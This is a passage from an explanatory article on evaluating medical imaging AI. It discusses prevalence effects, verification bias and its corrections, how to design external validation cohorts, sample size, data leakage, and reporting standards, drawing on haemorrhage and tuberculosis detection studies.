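| **Sensitivity** | 82.1% | 90.1% | 53.8% |
| **Specificity** | 97.0% | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| **PPV** | 64.8% | 93.4% | 53.8% |

(The article's text gives the emergency PPV as 68.8%, but 46 of 71 is 64.8%.)

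Prevalence explains most of the difference in PPV between emergency patients and inpatients. If the program had been as accurate in the emergency department as on the wards, its PPV there would still have been only about 69%. The same calculation for outpatients gives 83%, far above the 53.8% that Zia and colleagues observed, so the outpatients differed in something besides prevalence.

However, there were only 13 outpatient haemorrhages, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 25% to 81%. One more detection would have raised the estimate by almost 8 percentage points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since two groups with the same true sensitivity would differ this much in only about two of every thousand studies. The result is decent evidence that the program did worse in outpatients, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

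The age of the blood is a likely reason. Blood loses its brightness on CT over days and weeks, and four of the six haemorrhages that the program missed in outpatients were subacute, meaning no longer fresh, as were most of those it missed in inpatients. Sensitivity may have stayed high for inpatients because many of their scans were follow-ups of haemorrhages that doctors already knew about. That also makes the PPV of 93.4% less impressive, because many of the correct flags marked known haemorrhages. Aidoc later added a "follow-up" label for patients whom the program had already flagged in the previous seven days.

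Two-thirds of the haemorrhages were in inpatients, so the overall sensitivity of 85.7% mostly reflects the program's performance on inpatients. An outpatient clinic relying on that figure would expect the program to miss one haemorrhage in seven, but it missed nearly half of those in Melbourne's outpatients.

The share of scans that show a haemorrhage can differ widely even between emergency departments. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* reports a 2026 comparison in Geneva, where 15.4% of 2,153 emergency scans showed a haemorrhage, more than twice the share in Melbourne. Aidoc's program had a sensitivity of 84.0% and a specificity of 94.4%. The residents (doctors training in radiology) who first read the scans had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 99.6%.

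| Reason for the scan | Scans | Prevalence of haemorrhage | Program's sensitivity | Residents' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspected haemorrhage** | 1,235 | 20.1% | 80.6% | 96.4% |
| **Suspected blocked artery** | 761 | 8.9% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| **Other suspected brain disease** | 157 | 9.6% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The program was least sensitive in the group where haemorrhage was most common, so a hospital can't assume that high prevalence means advanced, easily visible disease. This may be because scans after a head injury reveal many thin bleeds, whereas a bleed has to be larger to cause stroke-like symptoms. The program missed 19 fresh bleeds that were 2 to 5 mm thick, but the study didn't test this explanation.

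The reference standard favoured the residents because it was the final report of a senior radiologist, who checked and approved the resident's report. If both overlooked a haemorrhage, the study counted the resident as correct. This could explain a small lead over the program, but hardly one of 12 percentage points in sensitivity.

### Routes to a tuberculosis centre

Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, compared five commercial programs on the chest X-rays of 23,954 people who came to three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Nearly all had symptoms. The centres recorded each person's referral source and asked everyone for a sputum sample, which they tested with Xpert, a molecular test for bacterial DNA. Three local radiologists shared the reading of the X-rays.

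| Route | People | Positive Xpert test | Earlier tuberculosis treatment | X-ray read as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Referral from a private provider** | 17,056 | 16.5% | 14.7% | 35% |
| **Retest after a negative smear** | 2,496 | 17.5% | 23.9% | 41% |
| **Referral from a public provider** | 485 | 20.6% | 9.7% | 29% |
| **Walk-in** | 2,992 | 6.8% | 9.8% | 63% |
| **Contact of a known patient** | 172 | 5.2% | 6.4% | 63% |
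| **Community screening** | 170 | 9.4% | 11.8% | 57% |

People in the retest group had already had a negative smear, a microscope test that misses patients with few bacteria. This had excluded the easiest cases, but more than one in six of the remaining people had tuberculosis.

All five programs had significantly higher AUCs among walk-ins than among the three groups that other providers had sent, except that Lunit's AUC did not differ significantly between walk-ins and public referrals. (A sentence in the article's discussion states the opposite, but the results section is explicit.) The programs may have done better among walk-ins because most walk-ins had a normal X-ray (last column), which a program can easily give a low score. Private providers had sent a higher share of people with damaged lungs, whether or not the cause was tuberculosis.

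A higher AUC didn't necessarily make a flag more reliable. With its threshold set for 90% sensitivity, the program qXR had an overall specificity of 74%. If both figures applied to every referral route, its PPV would be about 41% for private referrals and 20% for walk-ins. Specificity was probably higher among walk-ins, but it would have had to exceed 90% for the two PPVs to match. A clinic that began accepting walk-ins could therefore find that a larger share of its flags were false alarms, even as the program got better at telling sick people from healthy ones.

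### When only some patients get the confirmatory test

The Dhaka centres could test everyone because a sputum sample is safe and fairly cheap. Many reference standards are neither, which leads to partial verification. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives several reasons. When doctors use a PET scan to look for cancer that has spread, they can biopsy a bright spot, but if the scan shows none, they have no site to biopsy. X-ray imaging of the lung arteries with injected dye is risky enough that doctors consider it unethical for patients who are unlikely to have a clot. Some patients also don't have the test. In one prostate cancer study, 145 men met the criteria for a biopsy, but 54 of them never had one, for unrecorded reasons.

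Leaving the untested patients out of the analysis is usually a mistake. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, works through an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Investigators give the confirmatory test to everyone with a positive result but only one in ten of those with a negative result.

| | Everyone verified | Only one in ten negatives verified |
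|---|---|---|
| **Disease, positive result** | 80 | 80 |
| **No disease, positive result** | 90 | 90 |
| **Disease, negative result** | 20 | 2 |
| **No disease, negative result** | 810 | 81 |
| **Apparent sensitivity** | 80% | 98% |
| **Apparent specificity** | 90% | 47% |
| **Apparent PPV** | 47% | 47% |

The count omits 18 of the 20 missed cases, which makes sensitivity look far too high, and 729 correct negatives, which makes specificity look far too low. The PPV is right because it depends only on people with positive results, all of whom had the confirmatory test. A hospital that biopsies only flagged patients can therefore still measure the PPV.

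The Melbourne team had a similar problem when they used the program to look for haemorrhages that their radiologists had missed. They took 2,916 older scans and ran the program on those with negative reports. A neuroradiologist then reviewed only the 20 scans it flagged. Four showed a haemorrhage that no report had mentioned, but two of those had cleared up on later scans. Zia and colleagues counted only the other two and put the radiologists' miss rate at about 1 in 1,400. The real rate is probably higher, because the neuroradiologist would not have seen haemorrhages that both the radiologist and the program missed.

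### The Begg and Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a way to estimate what full verification would have found. It takes the disease rate among the verified patients with each test result and applies it to all patients with that result. Let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, and let d₊ and d₋ be the shares of verified patients in each group who have the disease. Then

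corrected sensitivity = N₊d₊ / (N₊d₊ + N₋d₋)

corrected specificity = N₋(1 − d₋) / [N₋(1 − d₋) + N₊(1 − d₊)]

In Alonzo's example, N₊d₊ is 170 × 80/170, or 80, and N₋d₋ is 830 × 2/83, or 20. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 80/100 and the corrected specificity is 810/900, which both match the true values.

The correction works here because the investigators chose the 83 verified negatives without regard to their health. It assumes that the confirmatory results are "missing at random", meaning that among patients with the same test result, those who had the confirmatory test are no more likely to have the disease than those who didn't. Doctors tend to violate this assumption because they order a biopsy for an unflagged patient when something else worries them. If doctors had chosen the 83 patients this way and included 10 of the 20 missed cases, the formula would have projected 100 missed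 cases in the whole group and a sensitivity of 80/180, or 44%. That estimate would be 36 points too low, a larger error than that of the uncorrected estimate, which was 18 points too high.

A study of chest pain shows how much can depend on the assumption. Alonzo describes 487 emergency patients who had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain, to look for narrowed arteries. Doctors did a confirmatory test on 50 of the 80 patients with a positive scan and 28 of the 407 with a negative one. Among patients who had the confirmatory test, sensitivity was 74% and specificity 65%. After correction for the missing tests, they were 24% and 94%. But 15 of the 28 patients with a negative scan and a confirmatory test had narrowed arteries. That is a very high share for people with a reassuring scan, and it seems likely that their doctors had other grounds for suspicion.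 If so, 24% is too low. Without any assumption about the 409 patients who had no confirmatory test, the data show only that sensitivity was between 10% and 83%.

Investigators can weaken the assumption if they know what the doctors based their choices on. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension for a prostate screening study, where the decision to verify depended on three tests. de Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which estimates each missing diagnosis several times from everything on record about the patient, then combines the results so that the confidence interval reflects the uncertainty. Neither method can account for an unrecorded reason, and investigators can't tell from the data whether there was one.

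Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity can depend heavily on a few patients. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 people at a screening clinic, 400 of whom have a normal image. Of those 400, 40 have a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of these biopsies find cancer, 77% if two do, 87% if one does and 100% if none does. One patient can change the result by 10 percentage points or more because each biopsied patient with a normal image represents ten such people.

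A simulated screening study of 5,000 people had a true AUC of 0.75. About 10% of them had the confirmatory test, and people with high scores were more likely to have it. Five runs on the same data gave corrected AUCs from 0.55 to 0.85. The correction was right on average, but the estimate from a single study was about as precise as one from 100 fully verified patients.

If no unflagged patient has the confirmatory test, d₋ is zero divided by zero, so the formula gives no answer and the investigators have to assume a value.

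### A worked example from Uganda

In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in and around Kampala, most of them without symptoms. They used portable X-ray machines and qXR, which scores each image from 0 to 1. The team asked for sputum only from people who scored above a threshold, initially 0.5 and lowered to 0.1 after five months. They obtained valid Xpert results from 7,219 people and found 382 with tuberculosis. They sent nobody who scored below 0.1 for the test, so 43,886 people, or 83% of those screened, had no confirmatory result.

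Analysing only the people who had the confirmatory test would have given misleading estimates of accuracy. At a threshold of 0.1, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity zero, because everyone tested had scored at least 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity would be 86% and specificity 66%.

Sung and colleagues therefore assumed a prevalence for the low-scoring group and used it to calculate accuracy for everyone. Their main assumption was 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that offered Xpert tests to all participants. They also tried several other values, up to 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence.

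| | 0.1% of low scorers have tuberculosis | 0.3% of low scorers have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden cases among 43,886 people** | about 44 | about 132 |
| **Sensitivity at 0.1, from these counts** | 382 / (382 + 44) = 89.7% | 382 / (382 + 132) = 74.3% |
| **Published sensitivity at 0.1** | 89.9% | 74.5% |
| **Published specificity at 0.1** | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| **Published sensitivity at 0.5** | 79.1% | 65.6% |
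| **Published AUC** | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The rough sensitivities differ slightly from the published ones because Sung and colleagues used only the 45,758 people they screened after lowering the threshold to 0.1, and allowed for people who couldn't produce a sputum sample. Specificity barely changes, because adding or removing 88 cases has little effect on a group of tens of thousands.

The fall in AUC is also easy to reproduce. The calculation placed the hidden cases at random among the low scorers, who make up about 84% of people without tuberculosis. A hidden case therefore outscores, on average, about half of that group, or 42% of everyone without the disease. If a found case outscores about 97.5% of people without the disease, the AUC can be calculated from the share of cases that were found. With 44 hidden cases, found cases are 90% of all cases, and the AUC is 0.90 × 0.975 + 0.10 × 0.42,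 or 0.92. With 132, they are 74%, and the AUC is 0.74 × 0.975 + 0.26 × 0.42, or 0.83.

The program and the images are the same in both columns. A difference of two people per thousand in the untested group determines whether the program meets the World Health Organization's minimum of 90% sensitivity for this kind of screening test or falls well short.

It isn't clear which column is closer to the truth. People with nearly normal X-rays should have less tuberculosis than the national average, which favours the lower figure. But the team recruited partly in neighbourhoods where they expected a lot of tuberculosis, and 0.8% of the people who scored between 0.1 and 0.2 tested positive. The published confidence interval for the AUC of 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) reflects the number of people in the study but not the much larger uncertainty about the assumption.

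The choice of whom to count also explains why published specificities for the same product differ so much. According to Sung and colleagues, three earlier studies of qXR version 3 found specificities from below 50% to 62% at 90% sensitivity. Those studies counted only people with an Xpert result, who had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. In Dhaka, where everyone had an Xpert test but nearly everyone also had symptoms, specificity was 74%. In Uganda it was about 84%, if the 0.1% assumption is right. A buyer who compared these figures without checking whom each study counted might conclude that the software had improved.

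The team could test a random sample of the low scorers to measure the prevalence in this group instead of assuming it. The sample would have to be large because the disease is so rare among them. If 1,000 people all tested negative, the 95% upper limit on prevalence would be about 0.3%, just low enough to make the right-hand column unlikely. With 3,000 tests, the team would expect about three cases under one assumption and nine under the other.

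The sampling rate can vary with the model's score. A team could test half of the people who score just below the threshold and 2% of those with the lowest scores, then use inverse probability weighting to count each tested person in the first group as 2 people and each in the second as 50. But one case among the lowest scorers would count as 50 cases, which brings back the instability that Cronin and Vickers described.

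### When patients get different confirmatory tests

When some patients lack the confirmatory test, investigators often use a second reference standard for them. Typically, flagged patients have a biopsy and the rest are followed up. This approach, called differential verification, avoids discarding patients, but it treats two different definitions of the disease as one.

Suppose 100 patients have lung cancer on the day of their scan. The model flags 80 of them, and biopsies confirm all 80. The other 20 have a repeat scan a year later, which reveals 12 cancers. The remaining eight cancers have grown too slowly to be noticed, so the study counts those patients as healthy and reports a sensitivity of 80/92, or 87%, when the true figure is 80%. If five other unflagged patients develop a new cancer during the year, the study counts them as misses too, and the reported sensitivity drops to 80/97,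 or 82%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better confirmatory test for patients with positive results than for those with negative results inflates both sensitivity and specificity. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the bias can go in either direction, which seems more accurate when follow-up is long enough for new disease to appear.

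It is sometimes debatable which standard is better. A pathologist can find a few inflamed cells in the removed appendix of a patient who would have recovered without surgery. Follow-up would have classed that patient as healthy. De Groot and colleagues point out that doctors arguably want to know whether a patient would recover without treatment, although withholding surgery from every patient to find out would be unethical.

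They also reanalysed a study of a bedside test for elbow fractures, in which the patient tries to straighten the arm. Patients who couldn't were meant to have an X-ray, and those who could were meant to get a phone call a week or so later. By mistake, 181 patients in the second group had an X-ray anyway, which made it possible to apply the correction for partial verification. Measured against X-rays alone, the share of patients who had no fracture among those who could straighten the arm fell below the 97% needed for the test to be useful. Some of those fractures may have been too minor to matter, which would explain why the phone calls hadn't found them. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied a similar correction to needle samples from breast lumps, which lowered their sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

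de Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference standard. That gives a full set of measures only if some unflagged patients have a biopsy and some flagged patients have follow-up. If every flagged patient has a biopsy and every unflagged patient has follow-up, the study can report the share of flags that biopsy confirmed and the share of unflagged patients who stayed well for a stated period. It can't give a sensitivity for biopsy-proven cancer, but a doctor with a scan to act on could still use both numbers.

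## Building the held-out external cohort

Investigators have to make most decisions about an external cohort before the test begins. If they want some patients the model doesn't flag to have a biopsy, they have to arrange it in advance, because a biopsy three years later reveals little about the original scan. They also have to decide which patients to include and who makes the diagnoses, because these are hard to change after people have seen the model's scores without appearing to adjust the result.

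### Where the patients come from

External patients can come from a later period, another hospital, another scanner or another care setting.

| Source of patients | What changes | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Later period, same hospital** | Treatments, referral habits, software updates | Probabilities that have gone out of date | Reliance on features peculiar to the hospital |
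| **Another hospital of the same kind** | Equipment, staff, local population | Reliance on one hospital's equipment or markings | Poor accuracy in earlier or milder disease |
| **Another scanner, same hospital** | Appearance of the images | Reliance on the scanner | Almost any effect of different patients |
| **Another care setting** | Stage, other conditions, treatment history, prevalence | Spectrum effects | The cause of a drop, if scanners and labels also changed |

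The easiest external cohort to build is usually one from a later period, because the hospital already holds the images. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, a formula that uses patient records to predict death in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. EuroSCORE's overestimation of risk therefore grew, but its AUC, which measures only how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline and would not have revealed the problem.

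Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, consider data from other institutions a more reliable test than later data from the same institution, because patients at one institution tend to be alike. They also warn that people return for screening. A woman's 2021 mammogram may be in the training cohort and her 2024 mammogram in the test cohort.

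A network for detecting hip fractures on X-rays, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, shows why the scanner matters. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random sample of patients held back from the same hospitals. When patients with and without fractures were matched on age, sex, weight for height, pain and recent falls, the AUC was 0.67. When they were also matched on scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The internal test did not reveal this because the training and test images came from the same scanners.

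The care setting probably matters most for referred patients, and distance is a poor substitute for it. Pennestrì (2025) gives the example of two hospitals less than 20 km apart. One has whole wards for severe COVID-19, and the other is an orthopaedic hospital where COVID-19 is a secondary diagnosis in people who came for surgery. A model trained at either could mislead doctors at the other. By the same reasoning, if family doctors will refer most of the patients, a nearby district hospital is a better test site than a famous university hospital abroad.

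Several sites are better than one if the developers plan to sell the model widely. Van Calster and colleagues describe a formula for predicting death from COVID-19 that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. For a new group, the 95% prediction interval for the AUC ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the formula might predict four times as many deaths as occur at one hospital and just over half as many as occur at another. A single-site study could have produced a result anywhere in these ranges. A hospital deciding only for itself has less need for other sites, although their results do show how much its own might differ from another hospital's.

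### Which patients to include

The safest design is to enrol every eligible patient in order of arrival, or a random sample of them, so that investigators can't favour clear cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a test in which researchers enrolled 1,357 consecutive surgical patients at one centre and generated every prediction before the final diagnosis.

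When a disease is rare, a consecutive cohort contains thousands of people without the disease for every few dozen who have it. Chalkidou and colleagues accept a compromise they call a hybrid study, in which investigators start with a consecutive series, keep everyone who has the disease, and add a random sample of those who don't. This avoids the extreme contrast of a case-control study, though the smaller sample of people without the disease will include fewer of the rarer look-alike conditions.

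Suppose a screening programme has 16,271 mammograms, 138 of them from women with cancer. A hybrid study might keep all 138 and one in ten of the other 16,133. If the model flags 124 of the cancers and 161 of the 1,613 sampled women without cancer, sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, as they would be in the full series. The PPV in the sample is 124 out of 285, or 44%. But each flagged woman without cancer represents ten in the full series, so the PPV there is about 124 out of 1,734, or 7%. The design reduces the number of images that the model and any human readers have to score, but investigators still need to know which of the 16,271 women had cancer before they can draw the sample.

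Exclusions should follow from the intended-use statement, and investigators need to count the patients they lose at each step. Scans that the model can't process are easy to overlook. If the model flags 124 of 138 cancers and rejects six of the remaining scans as unreadable, sensitivity is 90% with those six patients included and 94% without them. Chalkidou and colleagues advise reporting the share of people whose images the software couldn't analyse. They add that archives may hold only the final image from each visit, so a test on old images can't always show how often the model would have failed to process a blurred first attempt.

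### Who decides whether a patient has the disease

Whoever applies the reference standard shouldn't know the model's score. A radiologist who is unsure about a faint shadow may well call it a tumour if they know the model flagged it, and that decision then counts as confirmation of the flag that influenced it. Reviewing only the cases where the model and the original report disagree, as in the Chinese study of tuberculosis in outpatients, causes a similar problem because it leaves every mistake they share uncorrected.

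A single reader's opinion is a weak standard because even careful readers disagree. In one exercise cited by Van Calster and colleagues, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all of them agreed on only 52. A model had picked half of the images as positive, so the set may have held more doubtful cases than a normal day's work. Where no laboratory test or biopsy exists, Chalkidou and colleagues prefer a panel of qualified experts, and they want studies to report how often the readers agreed.

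The reference standard also has to suit the model's job. If a model is meant to replace a human reader of screening mammograms, but the study counts only the cancers that reader found, the reader will appear to have missed none, and cancers that only the model found won't count in its favor. Investigators therefore have to follow women with negative results and include the cancers that appear before the next screening round.

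If the study compares the model with doctors, the doctors should have the level of experience that is usual for that work. Chalkidou and colleagues also want the doctors' readings to come from real practice, because people read images differently in a laboratory exercise.

### Freezing the model and the threshold

Before scoring any external patients, developers need to fix and document the model's weights, software version, image preprocessing and operating threshold, along with the rule for unreadable scans and the result that would count as a failure. Otherwise they can adjust any of these until the result looks good, which in effect makes the external cohort training data.

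Testing several versions of a model on the same cohort and reporting the best result can overstate the model's accuracy, because some versions will score well by luck. Suppose developers try ten versions on 138 diseased patients, and each version has a true sensitivity of 85%. Each measured sensitivity will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 90% on average. Versions of one model tend to miss the same patients, so the inflation is usually smaller, but picking the best result never biases the estimate downward. Chalkidou and colleagues compare the practice to running many statistical tests and publishing only the significant ones. They propose limiting how many versions developers can test on any one cohort and choosing those versions by criteria set in advance.

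The threshold also needs to be chosen without using the external cohort. If investigators pick the threshold that gives 90% sensitivity in that cohort, their choice guarantees the 90% sensitivity they then report, so the result doesn't test the threshold. A hospital can choose a new threshold for its patients, but it needs to test that threshold on patients whose data weren't used to choose it.

Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptAD*, show how strict freezing can be. Their model uses a brain MRI scan to sort people into three groups: normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. They registered the protocol in advance, made every design choice on data from one research collection, and locked the final model with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. They then tested the model once, on 993 people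 from a second collection. Its AUC, averaged over the three groups, was 0.745 in the first collection and 0.780 in the second. Under a different definition of the diagnosis, the AUC in the second collection was 0.804, so changing the reference standard affected the result almost as much as changing the patients. They had named that definition as secondary beforehand, so the higher figure isn't suspicious.

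A hash can prove that the model didn't change after the lock. It can't prove that nobody had looked at the external data earlier.

### How information leaks into the test

Leakage means that the model, or the people building it, had access to information from the test set. The simplest case is a patient whose scans appear in both the training and test sets. According to Lepcha and colleagues, a systematic review of Alzheimer's models found that this overlap, along with using test data to choose models, had inflated many published accuracies.

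Two hospitals may share patients, particularly where one refers to the other. If a district hospital sends its difficult cases to the university hospital that supplied the training cohort, the same person may be in both archives, perhaps with the same scan under two numbers. Investigators should compare names and dates of birth where the law allows, and look for duplicate images where it doesn't.

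Leakage can also happen during image processing. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes researchers who adjust the images and select the useful features on the full dataset before splitting it into training and test patients. Data from the test patients therefore influences which features the model uses. A related mistake is to standardise brightness using the average of the whole external cohort, which is unavailable in a clinic, where the model receives one scan at a time.

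Hospitals can't fully check whether a large pretrained model has already seen their test images, because developers often don't publish a list of the training images. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, say that their framework for judging studies has no solution for undisclosed contamination. The best protection is to use images that have never been public, preferably ones taken after the developers finished training. If the model runs as an online service, its owner may also change it during the study, so Kachmar and colleagues want studies to record the exact model identifier, the date of access and the settings.

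### How many patients

Sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the disease, so the calculation starts with them. If Se is the expected sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error on either side, the number of diseased patients needed for a 95% confidence interval is

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

For an expected sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the cohort needs 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 138, patients with the disease. Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of consecutive patients needed, which is about 600 at a prevalence of 22.8% and about 16,000 at 8.5 per 1,000, as in breast screening. The same formula, using the expected specificity, gives the number of patients needed without the disease, but there are usually enough of them.

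Testing the model on subgroups requires far more patients. The table uses figures from the invented district hospital, where 5% of patients have lung cancer and 44% of those cancers are stage I, and from the Johns Hopkins screening data, where 21 of 24,427 women had both cancer and earlier breast surgery.

| Question | Expected sensitivity | Margin | Diseased patients needed | Consecutive patients needed |
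|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All lung cancers, district hospital** | 90% | ±5 points | 138 | about 2,800 |
| **Stage I lung cancers, district hospital** | 60% | ±5 points | 369 | about 16,800 |
| **Stage I lung cancers, district hospital** | 60% | ±10 points | 92 | about 4,200 |
| **Breast cancers after earlier surgery** | 90% | ±5 points | 138 | about 160,000 |

Johns Hopkins collected its 24,427 mammograms in about seven months. At that rate, collecting 160,000 would take nearly four years, and many of the women would be returning for a second or third time. No single hospital is likely to measure sensitivity after surgery this precisely.

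A study planned for overall sensitivity will therefore give only a rough estimate of sensitivity in treated patients. Among 2,800 patients at the district hospital, about 336 will have had earlier treatment and, if cancer is equally common among them, 17 will have cancer. If the model flags 15 of the 17, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 66% to 97%. Combining treated patients with everyone else would narrow the interval, but it would then describe sensitivity across all patients. Investigators can instead collect extra treated patients from other hospitals or earlier years, provided they report them separately. They can also accept a wider margin, or decide that the model shouldn't score these patients yet.

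The formula can give too small a sample when the model must meet a minimum sensitivity. If a hospital requires the lower end of the interval to be above 85% and the true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 138 diseased patients has only about an even chance of meeting that requirement. Raising the chance to 80% takes at least twice as many diseased patients.

Many published tests are much smaller than this. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, calculates that with 100 diseased patients and a true AUC of 0.80, the measured AUC would fall between 0.75 and 0.85 in 95% of studies. With 500, it would fall between 0.78 and 0.82. He calls a test with three events among ten patients "window-dressing", since a mediocre model with a true AUC of 0.70 has a 6% chance of ranking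 them perfectly. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found simulations more reliable than rules of thumb for choosing the sample size. Simulations take more work but, unlike the formula above, can also cover calibration.

### What one external test proves

Suppose the cohort is large, the model was frozen and the result is good. Researchers disagree about how much that shows.

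*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that a test of a model is informative only about the patients and setting it represents, so anyone who calls a model "validated" should say for which patients. Its example is T-MACS, a formula from Manchester that estimates the probability of a heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain. A London hospital that wants to use T-MACS needs results from London. A study in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for either city, even though it is the most "external" of the three settings.

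Their argument also implies that if a model will be used only at the hospital that supplied its training data, a thorough internal test may be enough and external testing may add little. This is hard to accept for most imaging models because it requires the training cohort to represent the patients who will get the scan, and archives of confirmed cases usually don't, even at the same hospital. The hip fracture network also shows the risk of relying on an internal test, which it passed while depending on the scanner and the urgency of the order. It might have kept passing until the hospital bought a new scanner. Azizmalayeri and colleagues still see a use for outside patients when a model will be used only at its original hospital, because poor results on those who resemble the training cohort may mean the model itself is faulty.

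When a hospital can't collect its own cohort, Sperrin and colleagues suggest that it use results from another study and describe the "validation gap", the differences between the patients tested and the patients the model is intended for. If that study reports accuracy by stage or treatment, the hospital can reweight the results to match its own case mix, as in the earlier calculation for the district hospital.

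Van Calster and colleagues say that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients, measurements and medical practice keep changing. They cite 104 models for heart disease whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external tests. Adjusting for differences in the patients raised the external median to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from testing on patients who were more alike and therefore harder to rank. They also object to journals requiring an external test in every paper about a new model, since developers can pick a setting where their model does well.

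Van Calster and colleagues recommend more tests in more places, even though "never validated", taken literally, could excuse a developer from testing at all. They say that consistent results from tens of sites would be reassuring, but would not guarantee the same at the next one. Pennestrì, by contrast, is willing to call a model externally valid if its results hold up across hospitals and over time, and he wants regulators to require studies at several sites before wide use. Such a rule is attractive because external tests are rare. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) found them in 3.7% of machine-learning papers in leading medical informatics journals, though they searched titles, abstracts and keywords, so they probably missed some.

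In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before use and at intervals afterward. Their main example is Epic's commercial warning system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. The company then decided to adapt the next version to each hospital. Youssef and colleagues doubt that results from a similar hospital can replace a local test, because nobody has a proven measure of similarity and two hospitals with similar patients may still work differently.

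The usual objection to local testing is that many hospitals lack the resources for it. NHS staff and others interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* doubted that every site could keep up the work. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* found that rural hospitals lack staff, equipment and patient numbers. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that 61% of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models check accuracy locally, and that the hospitals with the fewest resources do so least often.

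More money might solve the staffing problem, but a small centre would still see too few patients to measure the model's accuracy precisely. A breast screening centre that sees 4,000 women a year will find about 34 cancers. If the model's sensitivity is 90%, a yearly test there has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on either side, so it would probably not detect a drop to 85%. Small centres therefore need results from elsewhere to answer the most important questions, such as how accurate the model is in early disease. Youssef and colleagues also propose fine-tuning the model on patients from a silent run. That may improve it, but those patients can no longer serve as an independent test of the new version.

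In practice, the positions are closer than their titles suggest. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the tests to the planned use, with local tests for a model that stays in one institution and tests across institutions for one that doesn't. For a hospital buying a finished product, it makes sense to start with published results from similar hospitals, since checking them takes little effort and can rule out a bad model. A local test can then catch large failures that those hospitals didn't have. If the local test is too small to measure performance on early or treated disease, the hospital still has to rely on the outside evidence for those patients.

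### What reporting standards require

A hospital can use outside evidence only if the paper describes the patients. Three recent standards cover this, and they do different jobs.

STARD-AI is a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, added 18 new or modified items to the 2015 version. Under *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, authors have to report:

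- where, when and how they found the patients, and whether the series was consecutive, random or a convenience sample
- exclusions of patients and of images, in the order applied
- how severe the disease was, and what the patients without it had instead
- any treatment between the scan and the reference standard
- whether the share of patients with the disease matches the intended population
- how an external cohort differs from the training data.

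TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a probability. It requires authors to report similar details about setting and eligibility, and also to describe any treatment patients received and compare the test patients with the development data.

PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging studies of such models. Kachmar and colleagues explain that it separates the quality of a model's development from the quality of its testing. It also assesses separately whether the choice of patients could have distorted the result and whether those patients resemble the ones the reader cares about. QUADAS-3, released in 2026, is the matching tool for accuracy studies. Reviewers apply it to one accuracy estimate at a time instead of giving the whole paper a single verdict.

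Authors can fill in every item on a checklist for an unsuitable cohort, such as one from a case-control study with 20 patients. They also sometimes leave items blank. In one study of acoustic recordings, the completed STARD-AI checklist has nothing in the space for the intended sample size.

### What US and EU law requires

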